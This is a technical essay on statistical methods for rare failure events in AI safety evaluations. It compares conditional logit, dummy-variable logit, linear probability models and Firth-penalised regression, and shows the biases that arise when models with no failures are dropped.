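The bias also affects conclusions about whether framing has any effect. The conditional logit gives a borderline result, with a 95% interval for the odds ratio of 0.97 to 9.3. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no data, is also borderline, with a p-value of 0.046 in its usual form and 0.077 in its exact form. With dummies, the interval is 1.8 to 45 and the p-value is 0.007, so an evaluator who used them would report strong evidence of a very large effect.

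Epidemiologists have long used conditional logistic regression to analyse matched pairs. In an example from Stata, each of 56 pairs contains one baby with low birthweight and one with normal birthweight. Only the mother of the low-weight baby smoked in 22 pairs, and only the other mother did in 8. The conditional logit gives an odds ratio of 22/8 = 2.75 for smoking, the same as the traditional matched-pairs calculation. Ordinary logistic regression with a dummy variable for each pair would give 7.6.

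### How the bias shrinks as groups grow

Suppose each prompt gets several responses, half to the plain version and half to the framed one. Suppose also that each prompt with any failures has exactly one, and that three quarters of these failures are on the framed version. The conditional odds ratio is then 3 at every group size. Solving the score equations with a dummy variable for each prompt gives the following results.

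| Responses per prompt | Odds ratio with dummies | Excess in β |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 4.20 | 31% |
| 10 | 3.35 | 10% |
| 20 | 3.16 | 5% |
| 100 | 3.03 | 1% |

The bias follows a similar pattern in the simulations that Beck reviews, even though failures are common in them. It is 100% with two observations per group and less than 5% with about 20. The bias depends mainly on the number of responses in a group, so 100 responses are enough to remove most of it even if only one is a failure.

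Beck also argues that researchers often worry about the incidental parameter problem when it does not apply. In studies of countries over time, for example, the number of countries is fixed, and more data means more years for each country. The number of intercepts then stays the same while the information about each one grows, so the estimator with dummies is consistent.

In safety evaluations, the bias from fitting a dummy for each group depends on what the groups are. If they are ten AI models, a larger evaluation usually sends more prompts to each model, so the dummies cause little bias. If they are prompts, a larger evaluation usually adds more prompts, each still repeated only a few times, so the bias remains. The conditional logit is therefore the better choice for evaluators who want an intercept for each prompt.

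With larger groups the choice is less clear. In Beck's simulations with 100 groups, the root mean squared error in β was 40% larger with dummies than with the conditional logit when each group had 20 observations, and 8% larger when each had 100. With 20 groups, it was 14% and 3% larger. Beck therefore recommends the conditional logit for estimating β. But in a later letter, he prefers dummies for groups of more than about 20 observations, because the conditional logit doesn't estimate intercepts and so can't give failure probabilities. An analyst needs those to calculate the average marginal effect of framing, which is the average change in failure probability that framing brings.

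Analysts can also combine the two estimators. Beck suggests estimating β by conditional logit, then fitting the model with dummies while holding β at that value. In his simulations, this gave more accurate marginal effects when groups had ten or fewer observations and made little difference when groups were larger. The standard errors from the second step are somewhat too small unless the analyst accounts for the uncertainty in β. Groups with no failures still have fitted failure probabilities of zero.

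### What the model cannot estimate

A fixed-effects model can't estimate the effect of anything that is constant within a group. In the ten-model example, each AI model belongs to one developer, so suppose the analyst adds a coefficient for belonging to developer 3. Raising that coefficient by 1 and lowering the intercepts of developer 3's models, D and G, by 1 would leave every fitted probability unchanged, so the data can't determine the coefficient's value. In the conditional likelihood, the coefficient cancels together with the intercept. The same is true of coefficients for an AI model's size, its release date and whether its weights are public.

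In its union example, Stata omits race for this reason and prints a note that race does not vary within groups. An evaluator who wants to know whether large models fail more often than small ones therefore needs a different method.

The regression can still estimate whether the effect of framing differs between developers, because framing varies within each AI model. For developer 3, the analyst adds a predictor that equals 1 only for framed prompts to that developer's models. But model G never failed, so the estimate would come from model D alone. No such estimate exists for developer 4, because none of its models failed.

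The choice of groups determines which variables are constant within a group. If several AI models answer the same prompts and each prompt is a group, a prompt's topic is constant within its group, so the effect of topic drops out. Differences between the AI models can still be estimated, because every model answers each prompt. Prompts that every model passed or every model failed contribute nothing to that comparison.

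A fixed-effects model also gives no usable failure rate for a group that never failed. With dummies, E's estimated rate is 0%, with an interval that is either missing or runs from 0% to 100%. The conditional logit gives no failure rate for any group, including A to D. Neither estimator can measure how framing affects E. E never failed on 50 plain prompts or 50 framed ones, which is compatible with an odds ratio of 1, 3 or 100 if its failure rate is low enough. An evaluator who applies the estimate of 3.4 to E assumes that framing multiplies E's odds by the same factor as for the four models that failed.

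### Separation in a study of novice uplift

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a biosecurity study, dealt with separation by keeping the affected data and changing the estimator. It compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, with 57 participants working on eight sets of biology tasks. Its main result is that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which multiplies the rate by about 3.4 but the odds by about 4. The paper does not describe the regression that produced the 4.16.

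Its statistical appendix describes a separate analysis of what participants wrote about their work. An automated annotator recorded, for example, whether a response expressed frustration or whether it corrected a major error, as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The researchers kept only questions with at least 10 responses from at least 5 people, and benchmarks with at least 8 such questions. For the yes-or-no outcomes, they planned to fit a logistic model with a separate coefficient for each combination of benchmark and condition, and random intercepts for participants and questions.

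According to the appendix, a large number of fixed coefficients can cause separation, so the researchers checked each stratum (the responses to one question under one condition) for outcomes that were all 0 or all 1. When they detected separation, they switched to ridge-penalised logistic regression, which keeps coefficients finite by penalising large ones. They also listed ridge regression as a last resort if the planned model and two other alternatives failed.

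Keeping these strata makes sense because the researchers reported effects on yes-or-no outcomes as risk differences averaged over questions. If nobody expressed frustration about a question under either condition, that is evidence that the risk difference for that question is small. A fixed-effects model with an intercept for each question would have discarded this evidence.

The check is stricter than it needs to be, since a stratum can be all 0 without making any coefficient infinite. Model C's plain prompts in the ten-model example would have triggered it, although C's intercept is finite. Such strata are common when groups are small. If 10% of responses express frustration, a stratum of five responses has none 59% of the time. Many of the published estimates may therefore come from the ridge regression, but the results tables do not show which ones. The appendix also omits the strength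 of the penalty, which partly determines the estimates for strata with no variation.

The accuracy results also contain an all-zero group, a coding task called Evasion on which no novice scored any points, with or without a language model. Zhang and colleagues report that both sets of novices failed it. If the task had pass-fail scoring, a logistic regression with an intercept for each task would have dropped it, and the estimated uplift would have been based only on tasks that at least one participant could do.

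## What is biased when groups without failures are discarded

The results from models E to J do not affect a fixed-effects estimate of the framing effect, so an analyst might delete their 600 rows and keep only the other four models. This leaves the odds ratio unchanged but makes the risk difference two and a half times as large.

### What changes and what stays the same

| Measure | All ten models | Models A to D only |
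|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, plain prompts | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Failure rate, framed prompts | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| Risk difference | 3.2 points | 8.0 points |
| Ratio of the two failure rates | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Odds ratio from pooled totals | 3.10 | 3.27 |
| Odds ratio, conditional logit | 3.36 | 3.36 |
| Odds ratio, Mantel-Haenszel by model | 3.43 | 3.43 |

The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is a simple way to combine results from several groups, and its calculation shows why the clean models don't affect the estimate. For each model, the analyst multiplies framed failures by plain passes, and framed passes by plain failures. Model A gives 6 × 48 = 288 and 44 × 2 = 88. The analyst then adds up each product across the models and divides the first sum by the second, which gives an odds ratio of 1129/329 = 3.43. (If the groups differ in size, the analyst first divides each product by the size of its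 group.) Model E gives 0 × 50 and 50 × 0, so it adds nothing to either sum. *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* lists as a drawback that both the Mantel-Haenszel method and fixed-effects logistic regression exclude any hospital where all patients had the same outcome.

The failure rates change because of the law of total probability:

overall rate = (share of models with failures × their rate) + (share without failures × 0)

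For framed prompts this is 0.4 × 12% = 4.8%, and for plain prompts it is 0.4 × 4% = 1.6%. The factor of 0.4 cancels in the ratio of the two rates, but it reduces their difference from 8 points to 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 points. The pooled odds ratio changes slightly because odds are not exactly proportional to rates.

Discarding models without failures can also make a safety improvement look like a decline. Suppose developer 2 fixes model C, which then passes all 100 prompts. The failure rate across all ten models falls from 3.2% to 2.9%. But model C drops out of the restricted sample, and the failure rate in that sample rises from 8.0% to 9.7%.

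Medical researchers have the same problem when they combine clinical trials and some of the trials had no patients with the outcome of interest. By convention they include these trials for risk differences and exclude them for odds ratios. Friedrich, Adhikari and Beyene (2007), in *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency*, recalculated three published meta-analyses with and without them. Odds ratios changed little, even when more than 70% of the trials had no events, but risk differences changed more. In a meta-analysis of heparin after hip surgery, with 8 events among 245 treated patients and none among 292 controls, the risk difference was no longer statistically significant when the trials without events were included.

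Friedrich and colleagues recommend including such trials for odds ratios too, after adding 0.5 to each cell of the trial's table. This seems a poor idea for safety evaluations. In the ten-model example, it would give model E half a failure on plain prompts and half on framed ones, and so an odds ratio of exactly 1. With their method, inverse-variance weighting, the odds ratio is 3.16 for models A to D and 2.48 for all ten. The difference comes entirely from the added half-failures, because the other six models contain no information about the odds ratio.

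Risk differences don't need this correction if the analyst weights groups by size, as the Mantel-Haenszel risk difference does. *Rosiglitazone*, a re-analysis of trials of a diabetes drug, used this method on 54 trials with 30,242 patients. Sixteen of the trials recorded no heart attacks, and 31 recorded no cardiovascular deaths. With all the trials included, neither outcome increased significantly (p = 0.06 and p = 0.16). This is weak evidence of safety because the method, though almost unbiased, has low statistical power, according to *Utilization of the evidence from studies with no events in meta-analyses*.

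### The average marginal effect

The same problem arises when an analyst fits a logistic model and converts β into a change in failure probability. If p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βx)), differentiating with respect to x gives

dp/dx = β × p(1 − p)

The average marginal effect is the mean of this quantity over the observations. At a given β, a model with a 20% failure rate contributes 0.16β, and a model with a 1% failure rate contributes 0.0099β.

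Across the rows for models A to D, p(1 − p) averages 0.069, where p is the fitted probability from the fixed-effects model. Multiplying by β = 1.225 gives an average marginal effect of 8.5 points. Models E to J have fitted probabilities of zero, so their rows contribute nothing and the average over all 1,000 rows is 3.4 points. Because framing is a yes-or-no predictor, a more accurate method is to calculate each model's fitted probability with and without framing and average the differences. This gives 8.0 points for models A to D and 3.2 points for all ten models, the same as the raw risk differences.

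Software that drops the groups without failures usually averages over the remaining rows and reports the larger figure. The analyst can correct this figure by multiplying it by the share of rows kept, here 400/1,000. The correction treats the effect in the dropped groups as zero, which is reasonable for estimating the average effect if every group received both conditions in the same proportions.

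When some groups received only one condition, the data may not determine the average effect. Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Laage (2021), in *Identification and Estimation of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Logit Models*, show that a fixed-effects logit with few observations per group can identify β but leave a range of possible average effects. Suppose many models each answer one plain prompt, 2% of them fail, and the odds ratio for framing is known to be 3.4. If every model has a 2% failure rate, framing would raise it to 6.5%, an increase of 4.5 points. If 2% of the models always fail and the rest never do, framing would have no effect. A single response per model isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

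Having several responses per model narrows the range, because the analyst can see what proportion of models never failed, failed once, failed twice and so on. Davezies and colleagues derive the tightest possible bounds from these proportions and report that the bounds are narrow in practice, even with few observations per group. The calculation uses the proportion of groups that never failed, so an analyst who had deleted those groups could not compute the bounds correctly.

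### Lightly tested models look worse

So far, the discarded models could have been safer than the others. But discarding groups without failures biases failure rates even when all models are equally safe.

Suppose every model fails on each prompt with probability p and receives n prompts, so the expected number of failures per model is np. Models with no failures contribute nothing to this total, so all of it comes from the fraction 1 − (1 − p)^n that fail at least once. The expected failure rate among the models kept is therefore

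p / [1 − (1 − p)^n]

With a true failure rate of 0.5%, the formula gives the following results.

| Prompts per model | Share of models kept | Average failure rate of models kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 2.26% |
| 100 | 39% | 1.27% |
| 500 | 92% | 0.54% |

A model tested on 50 prompts must fail at least once to stay in the sample, so its recorded failure rate can't be lower than 2%. If one developer tests its models on 50 prompts each and another uses 500, the first developer's models can look four times as unsafe even when the true failure rates are equal. The same error occurs without any regression when a report lists failure rates only for the models that failed.

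The effect of discarding models without failures on comparisons between conditions depends on whether each model received both conditions. Suppose framing raises the failure rate from 0.25% to 0.75%, and every model gets 50 prompts of each kind. The models kept will have average rates of 0.63% and 1.90%. The ratio is still 3, but the risk difference grows from 0.5 to 1.27 percentage points.

Now suppose the comparison is between two safety-training methods, so each model belongs to only one condition. Models trained with the first method fail 0.5% of the time, those trained with the second fail 1.5% of the time, and each gets 100 prompts. Among models with at least one failure, the average failure rates are 1.27% and 1.92%. The ratio falls from 3 to 1.5 because deletion removes 61% of the models trained with the better method and only 22% of the others. Analysts can't estimate this kind of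 comparison with a fixed-effects model, so they would probably use a pooled or random-intercept model, and they would need to keep the groups without failures.

### Deleting the rows before fitting a different model

Deleting groups without failures before fitting does not change the conditional logit's estimate of β, but it can change the estimates from a model whose likelihood would have used those groups.

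The paired data from the previous section are a severe example of this. An evaluator gave one AI model plain and framed versions of 200 prompts, and the model passed both versions of 180 of them. The conditional logit gives an odds ratio of 3 with or without those 180 prompts.

If the evaluator deletes the prompts without failures, the remaining data have 16 failures on 20 framed versions and 8 failures on 20 plain ones. Ordinary logistic regression then gives an odds ratio of (16/4) / (8/12) = 6. A model with a random intercept for each prompt also gives 6. Every remaining prompt has at least one failure, so a pass on the plain version guarantees a failure on the framed one, which makes the two results on a prompt negatively correlated. Random intercepts can only produce a positive correlation, so the estimated variance of the intercepts is zero and the model reduces to ordinary logistic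 regression.

Skrondal and Rabe-Hesketh (2022), in *The Role of Conditional Likelihoods in Latent Variable Modeling*, analyse the general problem of selecting groups by their number of events, as when genetic studies recruit families because a member has a disease. Whether a family enters the sample depends on its outcomes, which depend on both its intercept and its predictors. Selection therefore makes the intercept and the predictors dependent, even if they are unrelated in the population. In a safety evaluation, a model that received few framed prompts would need a high intercept to fail at least once and stay in the sample, while a model that received many could stay in the sample with a lower intercept.

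The ordinary random-intercept likelihood assumes no such dependence, and Skrondal and Rabe-Hesketh conclude that its estimate of β is inconsistent in the selected sample. The conditional likelihood still estimates β consistently. *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness* reaches a similar conclusion about missing data, that using a fixed intercept instead of a random one allows missingness to depend on the intercept itself.

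With larger groups, β is less biased, but the estimated distribution of intercepts is still badly wrong. Fitting a random-intercept model to the total failures of all ten models, without the framing predictor, gives a standard deviation of about 2.7 in log-odds and a failure rate of about 0.4% for the median model. Fitting it to models A to D alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.55 and a median failure rate of over 7%. The second fit describes a set of fairly similar, fairly unsafe models, so using it to predict the failure rate of an eleventh model would give a rate that is far too high, with far too little uncertainty.

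An analyst who has only the groups with failures can try to correct for the selection with a truncated likelihood. This divides each group's probability by the probability that the group would have been kept:

P(k failures) / [1 − P(0 failures)]

If all models share one failure rate, the correction is to solve the formula above for p, so an observed average of 1.27% at n = 100 becomes 0.5%. With random intercepts, the analyst averages both probabilities over the distribution of intercepts before dividing.

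The correction depends on the assumed distribution because it uses the remaining groups to estimate the missing ones. In the ten-model example it hardly helps. Models A to D failed 8, 5, 3 and 16 times, and a fairly narrow distribution centred near 7% fits these counts well. Under that distribution, a model has only about a 1% chance of having no failures, so the analyst would not infer that six models are missing. Keeping the rows for groups without failures is much better, or at least recording how many such groups there were and how many prompts each received.

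### When framing affects some models more than others

The argument that discarding groups without failures does not bias β assumes that framing multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor for every model. If the factor varies, the estimate describes mainly the models that failed, and keeping the other models' rows in the data set does not correct this.

Suppose an evaluation covers 100 models. Fifty were trained against role-play attacks and fail on 0.2% of prompts, framed or plain. The other fifty fail on 2% of plain prompts and 6% of framed ones. Each model gets 50 prompts of each kind. About 41 of the trained models will have no failures, compared with about one of the untrained. The untrained models will produce about 200 of the expected 210 failures. The fixed-effects estimate of the odds ratio will therefore be close to 3, although framing has no effect on half of the models.

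Skrondal and Rabe-Hesketh note that the conditional estimate has no simple interpretation when the odds ratio differs between groups. It is a kind of average in which groups with more failures generally get more weight and groups without failures get none. An evaluator who suspects that a defence works against framing should therefore compare models with and without the defence directly, rather than read an overall odds ratio of 3 as evidence that the defence fails.

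The risk difference is more informative here. It is zero for the trained models and 4 percentage points for the untrained ones, so it averages 2 points over all 100 models. The difference in raw failure rates is an unbiased estimate of this average.

### The linear probability model

Some researchers avoid dropping groups by fitting a straight line to the 0s and 1s. The linear probability model with fixed effects is

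y_gi = α_g + βx_gi + ε_gi

where β is now a change in probability and ε_gi is an error term. Ordinary least squares can fit this model with every group included, since a group that never failed simply gets a finite intercept.

Beck shows what happens to those groups in a letter published in 2019, which he had circulated as a preprint the year before. Subtracting each group's mean from its x and y values removes the intercepts. Writing x̃ and ỹ for the results, the estimate is

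β = Σ x̃ỹ / Σ x̃²

In a clean group every ỹ is zero, so the group adds nothing to the numerator, but it still adds its x̃² terms to the denominator. The estimate is therefore a weighted average of the slope among the groups with failures and a slope of zero for the clean groups.

In the ten-model example, x̃ is 0.5 for framed prompts and −0.5 for plain ones, so each model adds 100 × 0.25 = 25 to the denominator. Models A to D together add 8 to the numerator. The estimate from these four models is 8/100, or 8.0 points, and the estimate from all ten is 8/250, or 3.2 points. The usual standard errors are 2.65 and 1.07 points, so the ratio of estimate to standard error is 3.0 in both cases. Beck suggests that researchers overlook the problem partly because this ratio barely changes. The two analyses appear to agree if researchers check only the sign and significance of a coefficient.

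One of Beck's examples is a study of whether democracies have better-educated leaders. Of its 1,146 country-years, 190 come from countries that never had a leader with a graduate degree. With all the data, the linear model estimates that democracy raises the probability of having such a leader by 26.0 percentage points. Without those 190 observations, it estimates 29.4 points, and a logit with country dummies gives an average marginal effect of 29.8. Dropping those countries therefore accounts for almost the whole gap between the linear and logistic results. In a study of Swiss naturalisation, Beck found that the estimated effect of coming from the former Yugoslavia on the probability of rejection rose from about 30 to 36 points when he removed the municipalities that had rejected nobody.

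Because of this algebra, Beck advises fitting linear and logistic models to the same groups when comparing them, and reporting a linear model's estimate both with and without the groups that have no failures. He also warns against restoring the dropped groups and removing the fixed effects at the same time, because if the result differs, nobody can tell which change was responsible. A study of oil wealth and the survival of autocratic regimes made both changes when it refitted its logistic model without fixed effects, out of concern that they would drop between 26 and 64 countries.

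He also argues that we cannot tell from the data which of the two estimates is correct. The predictors may have no effect in the clean groups, where no events occurred, or they may have an effect that doesn't show because some unmeasured factor keeps the probability of an event too low.

For evaluations in which every model receives both conditions, this seems too pessimistic. Suppose framing raises model E's failure rate from 0.25% to 0.85%. In 58% of evaluations, E will have no failures, so the observed difference will be zero. In most of the others it will fail once or twice, and the observed difference will usually be much larger than the true one. Over many evaluations, these differences average to the true 0.6 percentage points. The zero is one possible value of an unbiased estimate, and we can include it without assuming that framing has no effect on E. If the aim is to estimate the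 average effect over all the models tested, the estimate should include every model.

The restricted estimate doesn't have this property. In the earlier example of equally safe models, framing raised every model's failure rate by 0.5 points, but the models with failures showed an average increase of 1.27 points, which is wrong for both the discarded models and the ones kept. The restricted estimate makes sense if the zeros are structural, for instance because a filter blocks every prompt to some models, and if the other models receive enough prompts that nearly all of them fail at least once. It then describes the effect among models that can fail. Beck is right that failure counts alone can't establish that the zeros are structural, but an evaluator can often look for a filter.

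### The case for the linear model when failures are rare

Timoneda (2021), in *Estimating group fixed effects in panel data with a binary dependent variable*, argues for the linear model on stronger grounds. He thinks it is wrong for a study of democratic transitions to drop countries that never had one, and compares this to selecting cases on the dependent variable. He recommends the linear model whenever fewer than 25% of outcomes are events, which would cover most safety evaluations.

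His evidence comes from simulations with 1,050 to 100,000 observations in 20 to 4,000 groups. In the main series, events made up between 1% and 50% of outcomes. For each data set he fitted a linear model and a logit with dummies, then compared their predicted probabilities at each value of the predictor with the observed share of events. When half the outcomes were events, the two models gave nearly identical predictions. As events fell below 25% of outcomes, the logit overpredicted by more and more, while the linear predictions stayed close to the observed share.

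However, the observed share covers all the groups, while the logistic predictions cover only the groups with some variation. The ten-model example shows the same discrepancy. On framed prompts, the logistic predictions average 12% over models A to D, and the observed rate over all ten models is 4.8%. The logistic model implies a fitted probability of zero for the six clean models, and including them lowers the average prediction to 4.8% too. The score equations guarantee this match. Timoneda himself says that the two sets of predictions would coincide if a logistic model could keep all the groups.

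If events make up 1% of outcomes and are spread evenly, 37% of groups with 100 observations will have none, and so will 82% of groups with 20. The average event rate in the remaining groups would be 1.6% with 100 observations per group and 5.5% with 20. Dropping groups probably doesn't fully explain why predictions are too high, since Timoneda also finds somewhat high predictions with 10% events and 100 observations per group, where nearly every group would have had an event unless the groups differed a great deal.

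His simulations also produced logistic coefficients close to the true value of 1. The logit with dummies gave about 1.02 with 100 observations per group. With 30 per group, it gave about 1.05 when events were common and 1.06 to 1.08 when they were rare. The conditional logit was closer to 1 throughout and showed bias only when events were very rare, at about 1% of outcomes. The criticism that discarding groups selects on the dependent variable therefore applies to failure rates and average effects calculated from the remaining groups, but not to the odds ratio. He did not test penalised logistic regression, which Cook, Hays and Franzese had proposed as a way to keep every group.

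The linear model also handles rare failures poorly, because it assumes that framing adds the same number of percentage points to every model's failure rate, which is 3.2 in the ten-model example. The fitted rates for model D are 14.4% on plain prompts and 17.6% on framed ones, although D actually failed on 10% and 22%. For model E the fitted rates are −1.6% and 1.6%. Treating negative predictions as zero, as Timoneda suggests, changes the predictions for the six clean models. This raises the average prediction for plain prompts from the observed rate of 1.6% to 2.56% and reduces the apparent effect of framing from 3.2 to 2.2 points.

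The linear estimate also depends on how the evaluator distributed the prompts, because it weights each group by the sum of its x̃² terms, which is largest when the group has equal numbers of plain and framed prompts. If models E to J had each received 90 plain prompts and 10 framed ones, each would add 9 to the denominator instead of 25, and the estimate would be 8/154, or 5.2 points. If they had received only plain prompts, they would add nothing, and the estimate would be 8.0 points, the same as if the analyst had deleted them. Davezies and colleagues make this criticism of linear fixed-effects models in general. Such a model estimates the effect only from groups in which the predictor varies, so the estimate can be far from the average effect across all groups if the other groups are numerous and their effects are different.

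In a balanced evaluation, the linear model estimates the average risk difference well, but so does subtracting one raw failure rate from the other. The linear model gives poor estimates for individual AI models, and it doesn't give an odds ratio that could be applied to an AI model with a different baseline failure rate.

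## Keeping every group by penalising the intercepts

Analysts who want a logistic model to give a usable failure rate for every group can add a penalty that stops the intercepts from going to minus infinity. David Firth proposed the most common penalty in 1993 to reduce the bias of maximum-likelihood estimates. It gives a finite intercept even to groups that never failed, but the size of that intercept depends heavily on the penalty.

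### Firth's penalty

Firth's method multiplies the likelihood by the square root of the determinant of the information matrix:

L*(θ) = L(θ) × |I(θ)|^(1/2)

Here θ stands for all the coefficients, and I(θ) measures how precisely the data would determine them if θ were their true value. For a single intercept and n responses, I(θ) is np(1 − p), where p is the failure rate. With 100 responses, this is 25 at a failure rate of one half and about 0.1 at a rate of 0.1%, and I(θ) goes to zero as the intercept goes to minus infinity. The likelihood can't exceed 1, so the product also goes to zero, and its maximum is at a finite intercept.

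According to *Existence of Firth's modified estimates in binomial regression models* (2023), Firth gave only an intuitive version of this argument. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, proved that the estimates are finite in any logistic regression without redundant predictors. They also proved that the penalty factor is largest when all coefficients are zero, which is when every response has a failure rate of one half. The method therefore pulls fitted rates towards one half. In Bayesian terms, the penalty factor is the Jeffreys prior, and the estimate is the peak of the posterior of θ.

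One of their examples is the Philadelphia 76ers, a basketball team that lost its first 17 games of the 2014–15 season. Ordinary logistic regression estimated the team's strength relative to the San Antonio Spurs as −19.24, with a standard error of 845, which is as meaningless as the output for model E. With the penalty, the estimate and its standard error were finite and usable.

### Half a failure and half a pass

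Suppose the ten-model example has one intercept per model and no framing variable. The information matrix is then diagonal, so its determinant is the product of the ten terms n_g p_g(1 − p_g). Apart from a constant, each model's part of the penalised likelihood is

p_g^(k_g + 1/2) × (1 − p_g)^(n_g − k_g + 1/2)

where k_g is the number of failures. This is the likelihood of a group with an extra half-failure and half-pass, and it is largest at

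p_g = (k_g + 1/2) / (n_g + 1)

The last column below gives the six clean models one intercept between them, so that they share a single half-failure and half-pass.

| Model | Observed rate | Penalty, separate intercepts | Penalty, one intercept for E to J |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| B | 5% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| C | 3% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| D | 16% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Each of E to J | 0% | 0.50% | 0.08% |
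| Total failures | 32 | 36.6 predicted | 34.2 predicted |

Model E's estimate is 0.5/101 (0.50%) with its own intercept and 0.5/601 (0.08%) with the shared one. The beta distribution fitted earlier to the same counts gave 0.15%, which lies between the two.

The Wald confidence interval for E, calculated on the log-odds scale, runs from 0.03% to 7.5%. The profile-likelihood interval, which contains every rate at which the penalised likelihood is not too far below its maximum, runs from 0.004% to 3.3%. The profile interval is clearly better, since its upper end is close to the exact limit of 3.6%. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, also recommends profile intervals with Firth's method.

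Neither interval is reliable for extremely low rates. Kosmidis and Firth point out that the estimate can take only finitely many values, so some true values are too extreme for any interval to contain. With 100 prompts, the Wald interval never contains a failure rate of 0.01%, because its lower limit is 0.03% even when no prompts fail.

### Adding the framing variable

With framing in the model, the penalty no longer adds a fixed half-failure to each group. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, describe it as adding two weighted copies of every observation, one a failure and one a pass. Each copy has weight h/2, where h is the observation's leverage, a measure of its influence on its own fitted value. The modified score equations are

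Σ_i [y_i − p_i + h_i(1/2 − p_i)] x_ir = 0, for each coefficient r

In the ten-model example, these equations give an odds ratio of about 3.2 for framing. The six clean models hardly affect it. Model E gets about 0.12 extra failures on plain prompts and 0.38 on framed ones, a ratio close to the odds ratio from the other models. The estimate of 3.2 is clearly better than the 2.48 we got by adding 0.5 to every cell of every model's table.

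The penalty does change the estimated effect in percentage points. Averaged over all ten models, framing raises the fitted failure rate by 3.6 points with separate intercepts and by 3.3 with one intercept shared by the clean models, compared with a raw difference of 3.2. Both are much closer to the raw difference than the 8.0 points obtained from models A to D alone.

### Many small groups

The penalty can badly distort the odds ratio when groups are small. In the earlier paired example with 200 prompts, the conditional logit gave an odds ratio of 3, and a regression with a dummy for each prompt gave 9. Adding Firth's penalty to that regression reduces the estimate to about 1.4.

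The penalty adds about half a failure for every coefficient, so with 200 prompt intercepts it adds about 100 failures to the 24 that occurred. For a prompt that passed on both versions, the fitted failure rates are 14% on the plain version and 19% on the framed one. At such high rates, a pass on the framed version counts as evidence against a large framing effect, and 180 prompts passed on both versions.

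*Mean and median bias reduction in generalized linear models* (2018) reports a more favourable result from fitting 83 intercepts to matched sets in a study of sterility and abortion. Firth's method removed nearly all the bias caused by the dummies and gave estimates close to those from the conditional logit. But each set included both cases and controls, so no group was all zeros. If the paired example left out the 180 clean prompts and the four that failed twice, its penalised odds ratio would be 3.9, much closer to 3. The conditional logit is therefore still the better choice for prompts with only a few responses each.

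### One intercept for all clean groups

Cook, Hays and Franzese (2018), in *Fixed effects in rare events data*, applied Firth's penalty to political data in which many countries never experience the event being studied. They wanted to correct the inflated marginal effects that result from dropping those countries. Their estimator gives a separate intercept to each group with at least one event and a single common intercept to all the others. They argue that groups without events contain too little information for separate intercepts, and that computation is faster with fewer infinite estimates to correct.

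The method assumes that every group would eventually have an event if observed for long enough. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when an event is impossible or goes unrecorded, so the method would be wrong for an AI model with structural zeros.

A common intercept also treats the clean groups as if they had the same failure rate, although the analyst has grouped them by their results. In the ten-model example, the profile interval for the common rate ends at 0.56%, which is too low an upper limit for any individual model because it comes from the invalid pooling of 0 in 600 described earlier. A single failure would also have given model F its own intercept and raised its estimate from 0.08% to 1.5%, about 18 times as high. With a separate intercept for every model, one failure would only have tripled the estimate.

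### Simulations with rare events

Cook and colleagues simulated data with 50 or 100 groups and 20 or 50 results per group. The groups' intercepts had a variance of 1 and a mean of −4 in log-odds, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 1.8%. The true β was 1. The predictor's group means also had a variance of 1. The researchers varied the correlation between these means and the intercepts, as well as the predictor's variance within groups.

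The first experiment used a correlation of 0.5 and a within-group variance of 1. The penalised estimator's root mean squared error for β was 51% to 73% of the random-intercept model's, 31% to 86% of that from a pooled regression with no group intercepts, and 75% to 92% of that from ordinary dummies. It was almost the same as the conditional logit's, at 99% to 100%.

The researchers then compared errors in the average marginal effect, which the conditional logit can't estimate. Each ratio in the table below is the penalised estimator's error divided by the other method's, so a value under 1 means the penalised estimator had the smaller error.

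| Correlation | Variance within groups | Groups | Results per group | Pooled | Random intercepts | Ordinary dummies | Groups with no events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50 | 20 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 50 | 20 | 1.02 | 1.16 | 0.15 | 48% |
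| 0.25 | 1 | 100 | 20 | 0.71 | 1.17 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 0.18 | 31% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 100 | 50 | 0.42 | 1.16 | 0.16 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50 | 20 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 100 | 20 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50 | 50 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 100 | 50 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 15% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 50 | 20 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.15 | 29% |
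| 0.25 | 2 | 100 | 20 | 0.74 | 1.03 | 0.10 | 32% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 50 | 50 | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.26 | 13% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 100 | 50 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.21 | 13% |

The penalised estimator beat random intercepts at a correlation of 0.5 and did slightly worse at 0.25. The paper's text and table disagree on the size of the gap in the experiment with a correlation of 0.25 and a within-group variance of 1. The penalised estimator's error is 27% to 47% larger than the random-intercept model's according to the text, but only 7% to 17% larger according to the table.

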